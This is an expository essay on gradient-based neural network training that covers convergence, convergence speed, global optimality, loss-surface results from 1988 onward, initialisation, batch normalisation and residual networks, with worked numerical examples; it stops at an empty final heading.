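# Convergence, convergence speed and global optimality in neural network training

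## The three questions about gradient-based training

A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. Training is the search for weights that make the function fit a set of examples. Almost all training uses gradient descent, which repeatedly moves the weights a small step in the direction that reduces the error fastest. The error is a non-convex function of the weights, so its graph can have several valleys, long flat stretches and passes between them. No general theorem guarantees that downhill steps will end at the lowest point, yet for large networks they often come close.

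Gradient-based training can go wrong in three ways. The weights may never settle, and may even grow without bound. They may move towards a good solution but take far too long to reach it. Or they may settle quickly at a point where the error is still high. *Optimization for deep learning* (Sun, 2019), a survey of the field, treats these as problems of convergence, convergence speed and global quality. Since the late 1980s researchers have changed their minds more than once about which of the three is the real obstacle.

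### Networks, losses and gradient steps

The simplest network of practical interest has one hidden layer. Ye (2026), in *Mathematical Foundations of Deep Learning*, writes it as

f_θ(x) = a₁σ(w₁·x + b₁) + … + a_mσ(w_m·x + b_m).

Each term is one neuron. It sums the inputs x with weights w, adds an offset b, applies a fixed nonlinear function σ (the activation function) and multiplies the result by a. The vector θ contains all the a's, w's and b's. A deep network feeds the outputs of one such layer into the next, and its depth D is the number of layers. A common activation function is the ReLU, which returns its input if positive and zero otherwise.

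Given n examples, each an input xᵢ with a desired output yᵢ, the training loss is the average error over them:

F(θ) = (1/n) Σ ℓ(yᵢ, f_θ(xᵢ)).

Here ℓ scores a single prediction, for instance by the squared difference between prediction and target, and F* is the greatest lower bound of F. F may have no minimum, because some losses approach their greatest lower bound without reaching it. For example, the loss usually chosen for yes-or-no classification approaches zero only as the network's output grows without limit.

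F* need not be zero either. Suppose a network has one weight w and predicts w for every input, and the training set has two examples with targets 1 and −1. If the loss on each example is half the squared error, the training loss is ½(w² + 1), which has its minimum, F* = ½, at w = 0. This ½ is representation error, which no training algorithm can remove because no setting of the weights fits the data exactly. A training algorithm can reduce only the optimisation error, which is F at the final weights minus F*.

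Gradient descent updates the weights by

θₜ₊₁ = θₜ − η∇F(θₜ),

where ∇F is the gradient, the vector of slopes of F in each weight, and η is the step size, which machine-learning practitioners call the learning rate. Backpropagation, an efficient way of organising the chain rule, delivers the whole gradient in one forward and one backward pass through the network. The full gradient still requires a pass over every example, so in practice people use stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which replaces ∇F with the gradient on one randomly chosen example or a small batch. Averaged over the random choice, the direction is right. A single step, however, can raise the loss, and for that reason Bandeira, Singer and Strohmer (2026), in *Mathematics of Data Science*, pass on the remark that "stochastic gradient" would be the more accurate name.

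In the one-weight network, the full gradient is zero at w = 0, so plain gradient descent stays there. But the first example's gradient at that point is −1 and the second's is +1, so SGD with η = 0.1 moves to 0.1 or −0.1 and keeps fluctuating for as long as it runs. Its long-run average loss is about 0.526, against a minimum of 0.5. An overparameterised network, one with enough weights to fit every training example, can avoid this because each example's gradient is zero at weights that fit them all, so SGD stays there.

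### Stationary points and curvature

Gradient descent stops moving only at a stationary point, where the gradient is zero. A stationary point can be a minimum, a maximum or a saddle point, which is neither. *The Global Landscape of Neural Networks* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a chain of two linear neurons with weights v and w and loss (vw − 1)². Every pair with vw = 1 is a global minimum, with loss 0. The origin is also stationary, with loss 1. A small step from the origin along v = w lowers the loss, and a small step along v = −w raises it, so the origin is a saddle point.

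The Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of F, helps tell these cases apart. Its eigenvalues are the surface's curvatures along the principal directions. At the origin of the two-neuron example they are 2 and −2. A negative eigenvalue means that the surface bends downward in some direction, and a saddle with this property is called a strict saddle. A local minimum has no negative eigenvalues, and a stationary point whose eigenvalues are all positive is a local minimum. If none are negative but some are zero, the Hessian can't determine whether the point is a local minimum. Ye gives the example of x³, which has zero slope and zero curvature at x = 0 but no minimum there.

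Three more quantities come out of the curvature:

- The sharpness is the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian. It limits how large a step is safe.
- The condition number κ is the largest curvature divided by the smallest. It governs how many steps are needed.
- The smoothness constant L bounds how fast the gradient can change: the gradients at any two points differ by at most L times the distance between the points. Where such a constant exists, the sharpness never exceeds it.

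### How the error divides

Users of a network care about test error, its error on data it has not seen. Sun divides test error into representation error, optimisation error and generalisation error. Representation error arises when the family of functions contains no good answer, optimisation error when the algorithm does not find the best member of the family, and generalisation error when the member that fits the training examples best does worse on new ones.

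*Error Analysis of Deep Learning* (Jiao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives the current formal version. On average, the trained network's error on new data exceeds the lowest error any predictor could achieve by at most the approximation error plus twice the statistical error plus the optimisation error. The approximation error measures how far the best network in the family falls short of the best predictor on the whole population of possible data, so it is closely related, but not equal, to the representation error inside F*. The optimisation error is exactly the training-loss gap defined above.

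Researchers mostly study each part in isolation. Sun notes that work on generalisation often assumes that training has found the global optimum, and that work on optimisation sometimes assumes a representation error of zero. Two of the three analytical chapters in the review by Jiao and colleagues set the optimisation error to zero and study perfect minimisers without considering how to compute them. This separation simplifies the analysis, but the parts interact. With a fixed computing budget, for instance, it can be better to accept a larger optimisation error in order to use more data.

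Within the optimisation error, Sun's 2019 survey describes three successive jobs: get the algorithm to run and reach something reasonable such as a stationary point, get it there as fast as possible, and make sure that the place it reaches has a low loss. The survey leaves this in words. A formula followed in July 2020, in the overview by Sun and colleagues. It covers the same ground with two terms, and in the notation used here it reads

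F(θ_T) − F* = [F(θ_T) − F∞] + [F∞ − F*].

θ_T is the vector of weights after T steps, and F∞ is the loss that the run would approach if it went on forever. The first bracket is the price of stopping early, and I will call it the speed error. The second is the global error, what would remain after unlimited patience. Sun and colleagues use the names "non-convergence error" and "infinite-time error". Sun's first question, convergence, has no bracket of its own, because it is the condition under which F∞ means anything. The overview assumes convergence when it defines the limit, yet it also counts under the first bracket the case of an algorithm that never converges at all. Strictly, such a run may have no F∞, and then neither bracket has a value.

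The formula also shows why much classical theory is of limited help here. The central task of classical optimisation is to prove that an algorithm converges, and such a proof may not limit the size of the second bracket.

### One small failure of each kind

Two functions are enough to produce all three failures, and the arithmetic can be done by hand.

The first example is the quadratic F(x, y) = ½(x² + 100y²). Its curvatures are 1 and 100, so κ and L are both 100. Gradient descent starts from x = y = 1, where the loss is 50.5, and each step multiplies the weight x by 1 − η and the weight y by 1 − 100η.

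**Divergence.** With η = 0.021 the multiplier for y is 1 − 2.1 = −1.1, so every step moves y to the opposite side of the valley, a tenth further out than before. After 10 steps |y| is 2.6 and the loss is about 337; after 50 steps |y| is 117 and the loss is near 689,000. Meanwhile x shrinks towards zero. The loss grows without bound, so F∞ does not exist. The threshold is η = 2/L = 0.02. A step size of 0.019, less than a tenth smaller than 0.021, gives a multiplier of −0.9, and the run converges.

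**Slowness.** With η = 0.01, the steep direction is solved in one step because its multiplier is zero. The flat direction shrinks by a factor of 0.99 a step, so reducing its error a hundredfold takes ln 100 / −ln 0.99, or about 458 steps. By then the loss is 0.00005. F∞ and F* are both zero, so all the loss remaining at any step is speed error. The best constant step size, 2/101, makes the two multipliers equal in size at 0.98 and still needs about 230 steps. The slowness comes from the ratio of the curvatures, κ. With κ = 10,000 and η = 1/L, the same hundredfold reduction takes about 46,000 steps. This agrees with the general rate Sun quotes for well-behaved convex problems, where reaching an error of ε takes a number of passes over the data proportional to κ log(1/ε).

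**A poor minimum.** Now take a function of a single weight, f(w) = (w² − 1)² + 0.3w. It has two valleys, one near w = 1 and one near w = −1, and the small tilt 0.3w makes the left one deeper. (A real loss built from squared errors cannot go below zero, but adding 1 to f would repair that and change nothing else.) Stationary points satisfy 4w³ − 4w + 0.3 = 0, which has three solutions:

| w | f(w) | Type |
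|---|---|---|
| −1.036 | −0.305 | global minimum |
| 0.075 | 1.011 | local maximum |
| 0.960 | 0.294 | local minimum |

Starting from w = 1 with η = 0.05, gradient descent converges to w = 0.960, to four decimals, within 20 steps. The speed error is then negligible, but the loss is 0.294 compared with −0.305 at the global minimum, so the global error is about 0.60. Running longer does not reduce this error. Starting at w = 0 does, because that point lies just left of the hump, and gradient descent with the same step size converges from there to the global minimum at w = −1.036.

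### What "converge" can mean

In the weakest sense, convergence means that the loss values approach a limit. They must do so if the loss falls at every step and cannot go below some floor. Sun points out that specialists do not regard this as meaningful, because the limit could be anything. For example, on the quadratic with the border step η = 0.02, y flips between 1 and −1 forever while x shrinks, so the loss falls at every step, from 50.5 towards 50. Anyone watching only the loss curve would conclude that training had finished, although the gradient length stays at about 100 and the minimum loss is zero.

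In the second sense, convergence means that the gradient goes to zero. A classical result guarantees this for gradient descent with a constant step below 2/L if F has smoothness constant L and is bounded below. Every limit point of the weights, meaning a point they come arbitrarily close to infinitely often, is then stationary. But a small gradient does not imply a nearly optimal loss. Bandeira and colleagues illustrate this with ε log(1 + eˣ), whose slope never exceeds ε. With ε = 0.001, the slope at x = 1000 is only 0.001, but the loss is 1. Its greatest lower bound is zero, which it approaches as x goes to −∞.

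The third and strongest sense of convergence is that the weights themselves approach a single point. The classical theorem does not guarantee this because, as Sun notes, the sequence of weights may have several limit points or none. If it has none, the statement "every limit point is stationary" is vacuously true, which the survey compares to saying "every dragon on the earth is green."

The loss can converge without the weights converging, though this first gap is narrow. There are infinitely smooth functions, including one nicknamed the Mexican hat, on which a descent path circles a valley forever while the loss settles. Absil, Mahony and Andrews (2005), in *Convergence of the Iterates of Descent Methods for Analytic Cost Functions*, ruled this out for analytic functions, a large class whose members agree locally with their power series, without assuming convexity or isolated stationary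 points. This follows from Łojasiewicz's inequality, which limits how flat such a function can be near a stationary point. *Gradient Descent Converges to Minimizers* (2016) explains that the inequality makes the total distance the weights travel finite, so they cannot circle forever. Sun thinks most neural-network losses satisfy a condition of this type, though he says this is not easy to prove rigorously for a generic network.

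The second gap is harder to close. Sun and colleagues show it with a chain of three linear neurons and the loss (xyz − 1)². Along the sequence x = −1/k, y = √k, z = 1/k, the product xyz is −k^(−3/2). The loss therefore falls steadily, from 4 at k = 1 to 1.27 at k = 4 and 1.002 at k = 100. As y grows without bound, the loss approaches 1 and the gradient goes to zero. The loss can therefore decrease along a path toward 1 even though it has no poor local minimum and can reach zero elsewhere. I would not read much into the example as a forecast of what training does, because Sun and colleagues chose the path by hand. Gradient descent with very small steps could not follow it, since it keeps y² − x² constant. But the example does show that convergence cannot be proved by considering only minima.

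Adding a penalty on large weights can keep them from diverging to infinity, but Sun observes that for squared error the penalty may need to be a polynomial of degree 2D, which is impractical. His working solution is to assume that the weights stay bounded and check this after the run.

The same assumption also compensates for the lack of a global smoothness constant in neural-network losses. Even the two-valley function f has no such constant, because its curvature, 12w² − 4, is unbounded. The curvature is 8 at w = 1 and 1,196 at w = 10. Gradient descent with a step size of 0.05 worked smoothly from w = 1, but from w = 10 it moves to −188 on the first step and past one million on the second.

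Evidence suggests that the weights of real networks often do not settle to a point, even when the loss appears to have converged. *Stuck in a What?* (Lipton, 2016) followed the paths of networks through weight space and found "large movements through flat regions of weight space" while the loss appeared to have converged. *On the generalization of learning algorithms that do not converge* (Chandramoorthy, Loukas and colleagues, 2022) starts from the observation that weights under SGD often oscillate indefinitely, and builds a theory of generalisation that does not need a fixed point. The one-weight example above shows that random sampling with a constant step is enough to cause oscillation.

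*GD doesn't make the cut* (2024) makes the stronger claim that weights can fail to settle even without random sampling and with a loss that never rises. Its example is a regression with ReLUs, in which the step size shrinks whenever the loss goes up. The loss stayed identical to the last digit for the final 1,000 iterations, while the sum of the absolute weights kept jumping between two bands. The paper presents this as real behaviour, not a numerical artefact. I am less sure, because the gap between the bands is of the order of 10⁻¹⁴. Double-precision numbers between 64 and 128 are 1.4 × 10⁻¹⁴ apart, so for a sum of that size the jump would be a single rounding unit.

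### Where the boundaries blur

The three questions overlap, and Sun acknowledges in his survey that "this partition is not precise". Some techniques he files under convergence, such as careful choice of the starting weights, also speed up training, and some results he files under global quality also settle whether training converges. He kept the division partly because the three had developed somewhat independently as separate research areas.

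Sun's own classification shows that the three questions overlap. *Optimization for deep learning* (Sun, 2020), the April revision of the survey, adds a diagram that groups convergence and speed as "local issues" and separates them from "global issues". The diagram puts vanishing gradients, where the slope shrinks almost to nothing as it passes back through the layers, under convergence. It puts plateaus, regions where the slope is almost nothing, under global issues. Sun also writes that vanishing gradients do harm mainly by slowing training, so near-zero slopes bear on all three questions.

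The toy examples behave the same way. With the same function f and step size, the starting point alone decided whether gradient descent ended in a poor minimum, reached the global one or diverged. If F∞ is the long-run average loss of the jittering one-weight network, 0.526, the formula gives a global error of 0.026, even though the loss is bowl-shaped and has no bad minimum to get stuck in. Shrinking the step size over time fixes this, and most people would call it a convergence problem.

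There is also one condition that answers all three questions together. F satisfies the Polyak–Łojasiewicz (PL) condition if, for some constant μ > 0 and at every θ,

½‖∇F(θ)‖² ≥ μ(F(θ) − F*).

In words, the gradient can be small only where the loss is close to its lowest value, so every stationary point is a global minimum. Bandeira and colleagues prove that if F is also L-smooth, gradient descent with step size η = 1/L multiplies the excess loss by at most 1 − μ/L at each step, and the weights converge to a point where the loss equals F*.

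The function x² + 3 sin²x satisfies the condition with μ = 1/32 even though it is not convex. It has L = 8, so the theorem guarantees that the excess loss falls by a factor of 100 within about 1,180 steps from any starting point. The two-valley function f fails the condition because its gradient is zero at w = 0.960, where the excess loss is 0.60.

Bandeira and colleagues caution that the condition is strong and that optimisation problems in data science often violate it. Very wide networks are a partial exception. Jiao and colleagues describe how, under suitable assumptions about the data and the starting weights, an inequality of exactly this form holds along the path that squared-error training takes.

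## Local minima and vanishing gradients, 1988 to 2015

Backpropagation gave researchers in the 1980s a practical way to train networks with hidden layers, but it was very slow, and theorists asked whether a better algorithm could exist. Their first answers were discouraging. They concerned global optimality, or whether training can reach the lowest loss at all.

### A three-node network and a single neuron

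Blum and Rivest's *Training a 3-Node Neural Network is NP-Complete* (1988) studies a network with n inputs, each 0 or 1, two hidden nodes that each receive every input, and one output node that takes only the hidden nodes' outputs. Each node is a threshold unit, which outputs +1 if a weighted sum of its inputs exceeds a threshold and −1 otherwise. The training problem is to decide whether any weights and thresholds make the network classify every example in a given labelled list correctly.

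Blum and Rivest proved that it is NP-complete to decide whether a three-node network has weights that classify every training example correctly. Checking a proposed set of weights is quick, but a fast method that always answered the question would also give fast methods for the travelling salesman problem and many other problems for which nobody has found one.

In the proof, each hidden node cuts the space of inputs with a plane, and the output node can only tell apart the regions that the two planes create, so training amounts to placing two planes. Blum and Rivest showed that set splitting, which was already known to be NP-complete, can be rewritten as a plane-placing problem. In set splitting, one is given a set of items and some groups of those items, and must sort the items into two boxes so that no group ends up entirely in one box.

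With three items and the groups {1, 2} and {2, 3}, Blum and Rivest's recipe turns each item into a negative example with a single 1 in that item's position, giving 100, 010 and 001. It turns each group into a positive example with 1s for its members, giving 110 and 011, and adds 000 as another positive example. Putting item 2 in one box and items 1 and 3 in the other splits both groups, which solves the puzzle. It also solves the training problem, because one plane can cut off 010 and the other can cut off 100 and 001, while all the positive examples stay on the origin's side of both. Conversely, a plane that cut off every member of a group would also cut off the group's positive example, so a valid pair of planes always yields a valid sorting. Six extra examples in three extra dimensions stop the output node from combining the planes in any other way.

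Blum and Rivest extended a 1987 result by Stephen Judd, who had shown that training larger and more irregular networks is NP-complete, even if the network only has to get two-thirds of the examples right.

Gradient descent cannot train threshold units, because their output is flat except at the jump. Blum and Rivest believed that their theorem also holds for smooth units but did not prove it. By 1995 others had proved a similar result for a three-node network with one particular continuous activation function. Abrahamsen and colleagues later proved, in *Training Neural Networks is ER-complete*, that finding weights that bring the total error below a given level is exactly as hard as deciding whether a system of polynomial equations and inequalities with integer coefficients has a solution in real numbers. Most theorists expect such problems to be harder than anything in NP.

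A second group of results described the loss surface. In 1989, Sontag and Sussmann's *Backpropagation Can Give Rise to Spurious Local Minima* showed that the loss of a network with no hidden layer can have a local minimum that is not global. Their example is a network with four weights and a threshold, trained on 125 binary examples with squared error. In the mid-1990s, Auer, Herbster and Warmuth's *Exponentially many local minima for single neurons* showed that the squared error of one neuron with d inputs can have ⌊n/d⌋^d distinct local minima on n suitably chosen examples, where ⌊n/d⌋ is n/d rounded down. Ten examples with two inputs can give 25 minima, and a hundred examples with ten inputs can give ten billion.

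The construction depends on saturation. The neuron applies the logistic function, which maps any number to the range from 0 to 1, so an example's error barely changes once the weighted input is large in either direction. One illustration uses a single weight w and two examples, with inputs 10 and 0.7 and targets 0.55 and 0.25. The summed squared error has one minimum near w = 0.01, with value 0.064, and another near w = −1.57, with value 0.30. Between them the error rises to 0.32. Around the second minimum, the first example's output stays near 0 and its error stays near 0.30, so the second example's error determines where the minimum lies. Each further example, at a suitably different scale, can add another minimum. When examples are placed along each of d axes, every combination of the minima along the separate axes is a minimum of the total error.

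Auer and colleagues also found two conditions under which every local minimum of the single-neuron loss is global. If some weight vector fits every example exactly, the loss never falls as the weights move away from that vector in a straight line, so every minimum has zero loss. If the logistic function is paired with the entropic loss (the usual logarithmic loss for classification) instead of the squared error, the loss is convex even when no weights fit the data. They left open whether natural data ever produce exponentially many minima.

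Poor local minima also occur with non-saturating neurons. Rister and Rubin (2016), in *Piecewise convexity of artificial neural networks*, showed that a single ReLU neuron with squared error can have arbitrarily poor local minima, depending on the data. *Spurious Local Minima are Common in Two-Layer ReLU Neural Networks* (2017) reports that for some single-neuron data sets, the probability of starting in a bad basin is exponentially high in the dimension.

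### Linear networks

In 1988, several researchers believed, based on many simulations, that local minima were not a serious problem for backpropagation, either because it found global minima or because the local ones it found were good enough. But nobody had a theorem to support this. In *Neural Networks and Principal Component Analysis*, Baldi and Hornik proved one for a simplified network with one hidden layer and no nonlinear activation function, which multiplies its input by a matrix B and then by a matrix A. They showed that, under mild conditions on the data, the network's squared error has a single minimum and every other stationary point is a saddle. The minimum is unique only up to rescaling or mixing of the hidden neurons, since replacing A by AC and B by C⁻¹B, for an invertible matrix C, leaves the product AB unchanged.

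Suppose the network must compress three numbers into one hidden neuron and then reconstruct them, and the data have sums of squares 5, 2 and 1 along their three principal directions. The network can keep only one direction. Keeping the first gives an error of 2 + 1 = 3, keeping the second gives 6, and keeping the third gives 7. All three choices are stationary points, but only the first is a minimum. At the other two, rotating the kept direction slightly towards a better one lowers the error.

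Baldi and Hornik asserted that the main features remain with more hidden layers. Kawaguchi (2016) proved this in *Deep Learning without Poor Local Minima*, but also showed that networks with more than one hidden layer have saddles at which the Hessian has no negative eigenvalue. These saddles are not strict, so the curvature there does not indicate a direction of descent. Baldi pointed out that even with one hidden layer, saddles at lower error are harder to escape because fewer directions lead downhill.

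### What worst-case hardness implies

The NP-completeness result implies that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can train the three-node network correctly on every data set, however its step size and starting point are chosen. The hard data sets in the proof are built from set-splitting puzzles, so the theorem leaves open how hard it is to train on photographs or speech. It also doesn't show how gradient descent would fail on a hard data set. A run could stop at a poor minimum, or it could head for a good one but take an astronomical number of steps.

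The hardness result also assumes a fixed network, but practitioners can choose a different one. Blum and Rivest gave an example of how much this choice matters. Training a network whose output node computes the exclusive-or of two hidden threshold units is still NP-complete when inputs can take three values. But the two units disagree exactly when the product of their weighted sums is negative, and that product is a quadratic function of the inputs. A single threshold unit that also receives all pairwise products of the inputs can therefore classify the same examples, and linear programming finds this larger model's weights in polynomial time.

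Hardt and Recht (2021) remark in *Patterns, Predictions, and Actions* that training is often easy in practice despite the hardness results. They say anyone can download the code for a leading network, turn off its regularisation, and quickly reach a global optimum. Wide networks can fit all their training data, much like the exactly fitted neuron of Auer and colleagues. The proofs about wide networks came between 2018 and 2020. In the 1990s and 2000s, though, people who tried to train networks with many layers usually failed, often for reasons that had little to do with local minima.

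### Vanishing and exploding gradients

Auer and colleagues had already warned about flat regions, where a saturated neuron has almost no gradient and the weights hardly move. Depth creates flat regions even without saturation. The simplest demonstration, which Sun uses, is a chain of D linear neurons with one weight each, trained to multiply its input by 1:

F = ½(w₁w₂…w_D − 1)².

The partial derivative with respect to any one weight is the error, w₁w₂…w_D − 1, times the product of all the other weights. With 20 layers, that product has 19 factors and is usually very large or very small.

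If all 20 weights are 0.5, the product of any 19 of them is about 0.0000019. The error is almost exactly −1 and the loss almost exactly ½, so the network is far from a solution, yet each partial derivative is only about −0.0000019. Gradient descent with η = 0.05 reaches the global minimum at w = 1, but it takes about 291,000 steps. Starting from 0.9 with the same η, it takes about a dozen.

If all the weights are 2, the product of the other 19 is 524,288 and the error is 1,048,575, so each partial derivative is about 5.5 × 10¹¹. One step with η = 0.05 sends every weight to about −27 billion, and the next gradient is too large for a double-precision number. The sharpness at the starting point is about 10¹³, so by the 2/L rule a safe step size there would be around 2 × 10⁻¹³. With that step size, the run that started from 0.5 would need something like 10¹⁷ steps, so neither step size is practical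 for both starting points.

Sun also plots a one-weight version, (w⁷ − 1)², which has a long shelf around w = 0, steep walls further out, and a narrow basin around w = 1. The slope is −0.0009 at w = 0.2, about 108 at w = 1.2 and about 114,000 at w = 2. The slope is already −2.9 at w = 0.8, so the really flat part is narrower than the range from −0.8 to 0.8 that Sun describes as nearly flat. That whole range does look flat on a plot tall enough to show the walls.

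Sun says that gradient descent starting at w = −1 takes a long time to cross the shelf. With any step size below 1/28, it never crosses. The slope is exactly zero at w = 0, and the weight approaches zero from the left without passing it. The loss settles at 1, and the run fails at a stationary point that is neither a minimum nor a maximum.

With separate weights, gradient descent can get past the flat region, because one weight reaches zero before the others. Shamir (2018), in *Exponential Convergence Time of Gradient Descent for One-Dimensional Deep Linear Neural Networks*, worked out how long this takes. He considered losses that depend only on the product of the D weights, such as (w₁…w_D + 1)², for which the product should be −1, and weights that start near +1. (Sun's version swaps the signs.) At first all the weights shrink. Once they are somewhat below 1, their product is exponentially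 small in D, and so is every partial derivative. The weights then change very slowly until one turns negative, after which the others grow again and the loss falls quickly. Shamir proved that the number of steps grows at least exponentially with depth, for any step size below a fixed constant. He also proved that the number is not much worse than exponential, so gradient descent does eventually converge.

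The loss in Shamir's theorem has no bad local minima, just like the loss of Baldi and Hornik's linear networks. The theorem therefore shows that gradient descent can be too slow to be practical even when every local minimum is global. Examining the stationary points of the loss would not reveal this slowness.

To test how far the result carries over to realistic networks, Shamir trained products of up to eight 25 × 25 weight matrices to equal minus the identity matrix, with up to a billion steps per run. Training time appeared to grow exponentially with depth for two of his three ways of choosing the starting weights, but not for the third, which started near the identity matrix but with larger random deviations. Shamir also tried other objectives and found that exponential slowness was not especially common. His explanation is that a single number must pass through zero to change sign, whereas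 a matrix can usually go around any particular point. He stressed that his theorem does not rule out learning deep linear networks by gradient methods in general.

### Choosing the starting weights

An obvious remedy for the chain is to start training where the product of the weights is neither tiny nor huge. For wide layers with random weights, Sun's survey gives the reasoning behind three standard initialization rules, which all aim to keep signals the same size as they pass through the network.

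Suppose a linear neuron multiplies m inputs, each with mean zero and variance 1, by independent random weights with mean zero and variance v, then adds the results. The sum has variance mv. LeCun initialisation, named after Yann LeCun, keeps this variance at 1 by setting v = 1/m. The number of inputs, m, is called the neuron's fan-in. The rule was designed for sigmoid-shaped activation functions, which are close to linear for moderate inputs.

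During the backward pass, the error signal at a neuron is a sum over all the neurons it feeds, so the same argument gives v = 1/(fan-out), where the fan-out is the number of neurons fed. If a layer's fan-in and fan-out differ, no single v satisfies both conditions. In 2010, Xavier Glorot and Yoshua Bengio proposed the compromise v = 2/(fan-in + fan-out), now called Xavier initialisation. Part of the motivation was that the revival of neural networks in the late 2000s had relied on pre-training, an elaborate preliminary stage whose main benefit seemed to be a good starting point for training.

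ReLU units need a larger weight variance because they set negative inputs to zero, which halves the mean square of inputs that are symmetric around zero. With v = 1/m, the signal's variance would halve at every layer and fall to about a millionth of its original value after 20 layers. Kaiming He and colleagues therefore doubled the weight variance to v = 2/m. Any constant error in the scale of the weights compounds with depth, so weights that are 20 per cent too large multiply the signal's variance by 1.44 per layer and by about 1,470 over 20 layers.

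These rules control an average, which is misleading in a narrow network. In a chain of single neurons, Xavier initialisation draws weights with mean zero and variance 1, and Shamir proved that gradient descent from such a start still needs exponentially many steps, with overwhelming probability. The mean square of the product of the weights is exactly 1 at every depth. But the average absolute value of one Gaussian weight is only about 0.8, so for a product of 20 weights it is about 0.01, and the mean square stays at 1 because a few products are very large. The problem is smaller in wider layers, which average over many weights. Sun cites a result by Boris Hanin and David Rolnick that, in a ReLU network with Kaiming initialisation, the fluctuation in signal strength between layers grows roughly like exp(D/d) for depth D and width d. At depth 50 this is about 1.6 for width 100 and about 150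 for width 10.

A stricter initialization method makes each weight matrix orthogonal, so that it preserves the length of every vector. Sun reports that Andrew Saxe and colleagues found that this made the training time of deep linear networks independent of depth, unlike Gaussian starting weights. Another group later adapted the idea to convolutional networks, the standard type for images, and trained one with 10,000 layers without any of the other remedies below. Its accuracy on new images fell short of the best at the time.

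### Batch normalisation

Good starting weights guarantee well-scaled signals only at the start of training. Batch normalisation, which Sergey Ioffe and Christian Szegedy introduced in 2015, rescales the signals throughout training. For each neuron, it normalises the inputs to the activation function by subtracting their mean over the current mini-batch and dividing by their standard deviation. Rescaling the network after each gradient step could undo the step's progress, so Ioffe and Szegedy made the normalisation a layer of the network so that backpropagation accounts for it when computing the gradient.

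The idea extends an old trick for linear regression, which is to standardize the inputs. When a line wx + b is fit to data with x = 9 and x = 11 using half the mean squared error, the Hessian in (w, b) has rows (101, 10) and (10, 1). Its eigenvalues are about 102 and 0.0098, so the condition number κ is about 10,400. Subtracting the mean of x and dividing by its standard deviation changes the inputs to −1 and 1, which makes the Hessian the identity matrix and κ = 1. Gradient descent with step size 1/L needs about 48,000 steps to shrink the error in the flattest direction a hundredfold with the original inputs, but reaches the minimum in one step with the standardized inputs.

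The reason batch normalisation helps in deep networks is less settled. Ioffe and Szegedy attributed the benefit to a reduction in what they called internal covariate shift, the continual change in each layer's inputs as earlier layers learn. In the later dispute, which Sun summarises, Shibani Santurkar and colleagues argued that this shift has little to do with the benefit, and that the method works by making the loss and its gradient change less abruptly. Another group held that the main benefit is permitting larger learning rates. A third measured the Hessian directly and found a few very large, isolated eigenvalues in networks without batch normalisation but not in networks with it. These later accounts fit together fairly well, since larger steps are safe if the largest curvatures shrink.

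Philipp, Song and Carbonell (2017), in *The exploding gradient problem demystified*, disputed the common belief that normalisation and careful starting weights had largely solved exploding gradients. They pointed out that the raw size of a gradient proves little, because one can rescale the layers of a trainable network so that its gradients grow exponentially, then adjust the step sizes to compensate. Their measure was instead the percentage change in the error relative to a small random percentage change in a layer's output. They tested seven types of untrained, fully connected network, each with 50 linear layers of width 100. In four of them, the measure grew almost perfectly exponentially with depth. Two of these four used batch normalisation, one of them with ReLU units and Kaiming's starting weights. The same ReLU network without batch normalisation was not among the four.

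### Skip connections and the 56-layer network

By 2015 these remedies let networks with tens of layers start to learn, but adding more layers made the results worse. He, Zhang and colleagues (2015), in *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition*, trained ordinary "plain" networks with 20 and 56 layers on CIFAR-10, a collection of small images in ten classes. The 56-layer network made more errors on new images, but it also made more errors on the training images throughout training, so overfitting cannot explain its worse results.

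Representation error cannot explain it either. Take the trained 20-layer network, insert 36 extra layers and set each of them to pass its input through unchanged. The resulting 56-layer network makes exactly the same predictions as the 20-layer one, so the lowest training error possible with 56 layers is no higher than what the 20-layer run achieved. The 56-layer run ended above that level. The difference between the two curves is therefore a lower bound on the optimisation error of the deeper network. (He and colleagues plotted the share of misclassified images, not the loss F, but the copying argument works for both.)

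On ImageNet, with 1.28 million training images in 1,000 classes, a plain 34-layer network also had higher training error than a plain 18-layer one throughout training. He and colleagues thought vanishing gradients were unlikely to be the cause, because they used batch normalisation and had checked that the backpropagated gradients kept a healthy size. They conjectured that deep plain networks converge exponentially slowly. Training for three times as many steps did not remove the problem, which is evidence against a mild slowdown but does not rule out an exponential one of the kind Shamir later proved for chains. The copying argument therefore shows that there is optimisation error, but not how much of it is speed error and how much is global error.

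Their remedy was to make the pass-through solution easy to find. A residual network, or ResNet, adds a skip connection around every two or three layers, so that a block with input x outputs x + g(x) and not g(x) alone, where g is whatever the layers inside the block compute. To pass its input through unchanged, a plain block has to learn a particular set of weights, whereas a residual block only has to push its weights towards zero. In most of the comparisons the shortcuts added no weights at all, so each ResNet had exactly as many parameters as its plain counterpart. The errors on ImageNet's validation images, which He and colleagues did not train on, were as follows:

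| Layers | Plain network | ResNet |
|---|---|---|
| 18 | 27.94% | 27.88% |
| 34 | 28.54% | 25.03% |

The 34-layer ResNet also had considerably lower training error than the 18-layer one, which is the result relevant to optimisation. He and colleagues then trained ResNets with 152 layers on ImageNet and more than 100 layers on CIFAR-10.

Hardt and Recht use the chain rule to explain why skip connections help. Backpropagation through a plain network multiplies together each block's J, the matrix of derivatives of its output with respect to its input, and this product vanishes when the weights are small. A skip connection turns each J into I + J, where I is the identity matrix. When the weights are small, I + J is close to I, so the gradient passes through each block almost unchanged. In a chain of single neurons, each weight w becomes 1 + w. If every w in a 20-layer chain is between −0.05 and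 0.05, the product of any 19 factors is between 0.38 and 2.5. Without skip connections, 19 weights of 0.5 multiply to about two millionths.

This does not make the surface well behaved everywhere. Shamir chose his start near +1 because residual networks suggest it, but his chain still took exponentially long when the target was −1. The gradient was reasonably large at the start but vanished during training. The size of the blocks' contributions also matters. Sun considers a residual chain where each w has mean zero and variance c, so each layer multiplies the mean square of the output by 1 + c. Over 20 layers, that is a factor of about a million with c = 1 and about 2.7 with c = 1/20. Fixup builds on this idea by shrinking the starting weights inside the blocks as the number of blocks grows, and according to Sun it trained ResNets well on ImageNet without normalisation.

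There is still no agreed explanation of why the plain networks failed. He and colleagues argued that the networks' gradients were healthy. Sun also thinks that vanishing or exploding gradients were probably not the cause, and points to a proposal by Emin Orhan and Xaq Pitkow that skip connections help by breaking symmetries in the loss surface. Philipp and colleagues reply that gradients can explode in relative terms even when the signals look stable, and say that skip connections reduce this growth. Both sets of measurements can be right, because Philipp and colleagues studied fully connected networks, He and colleagues studied convolutional ones, and they measured gradient size differently.

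### Convergence and speed together

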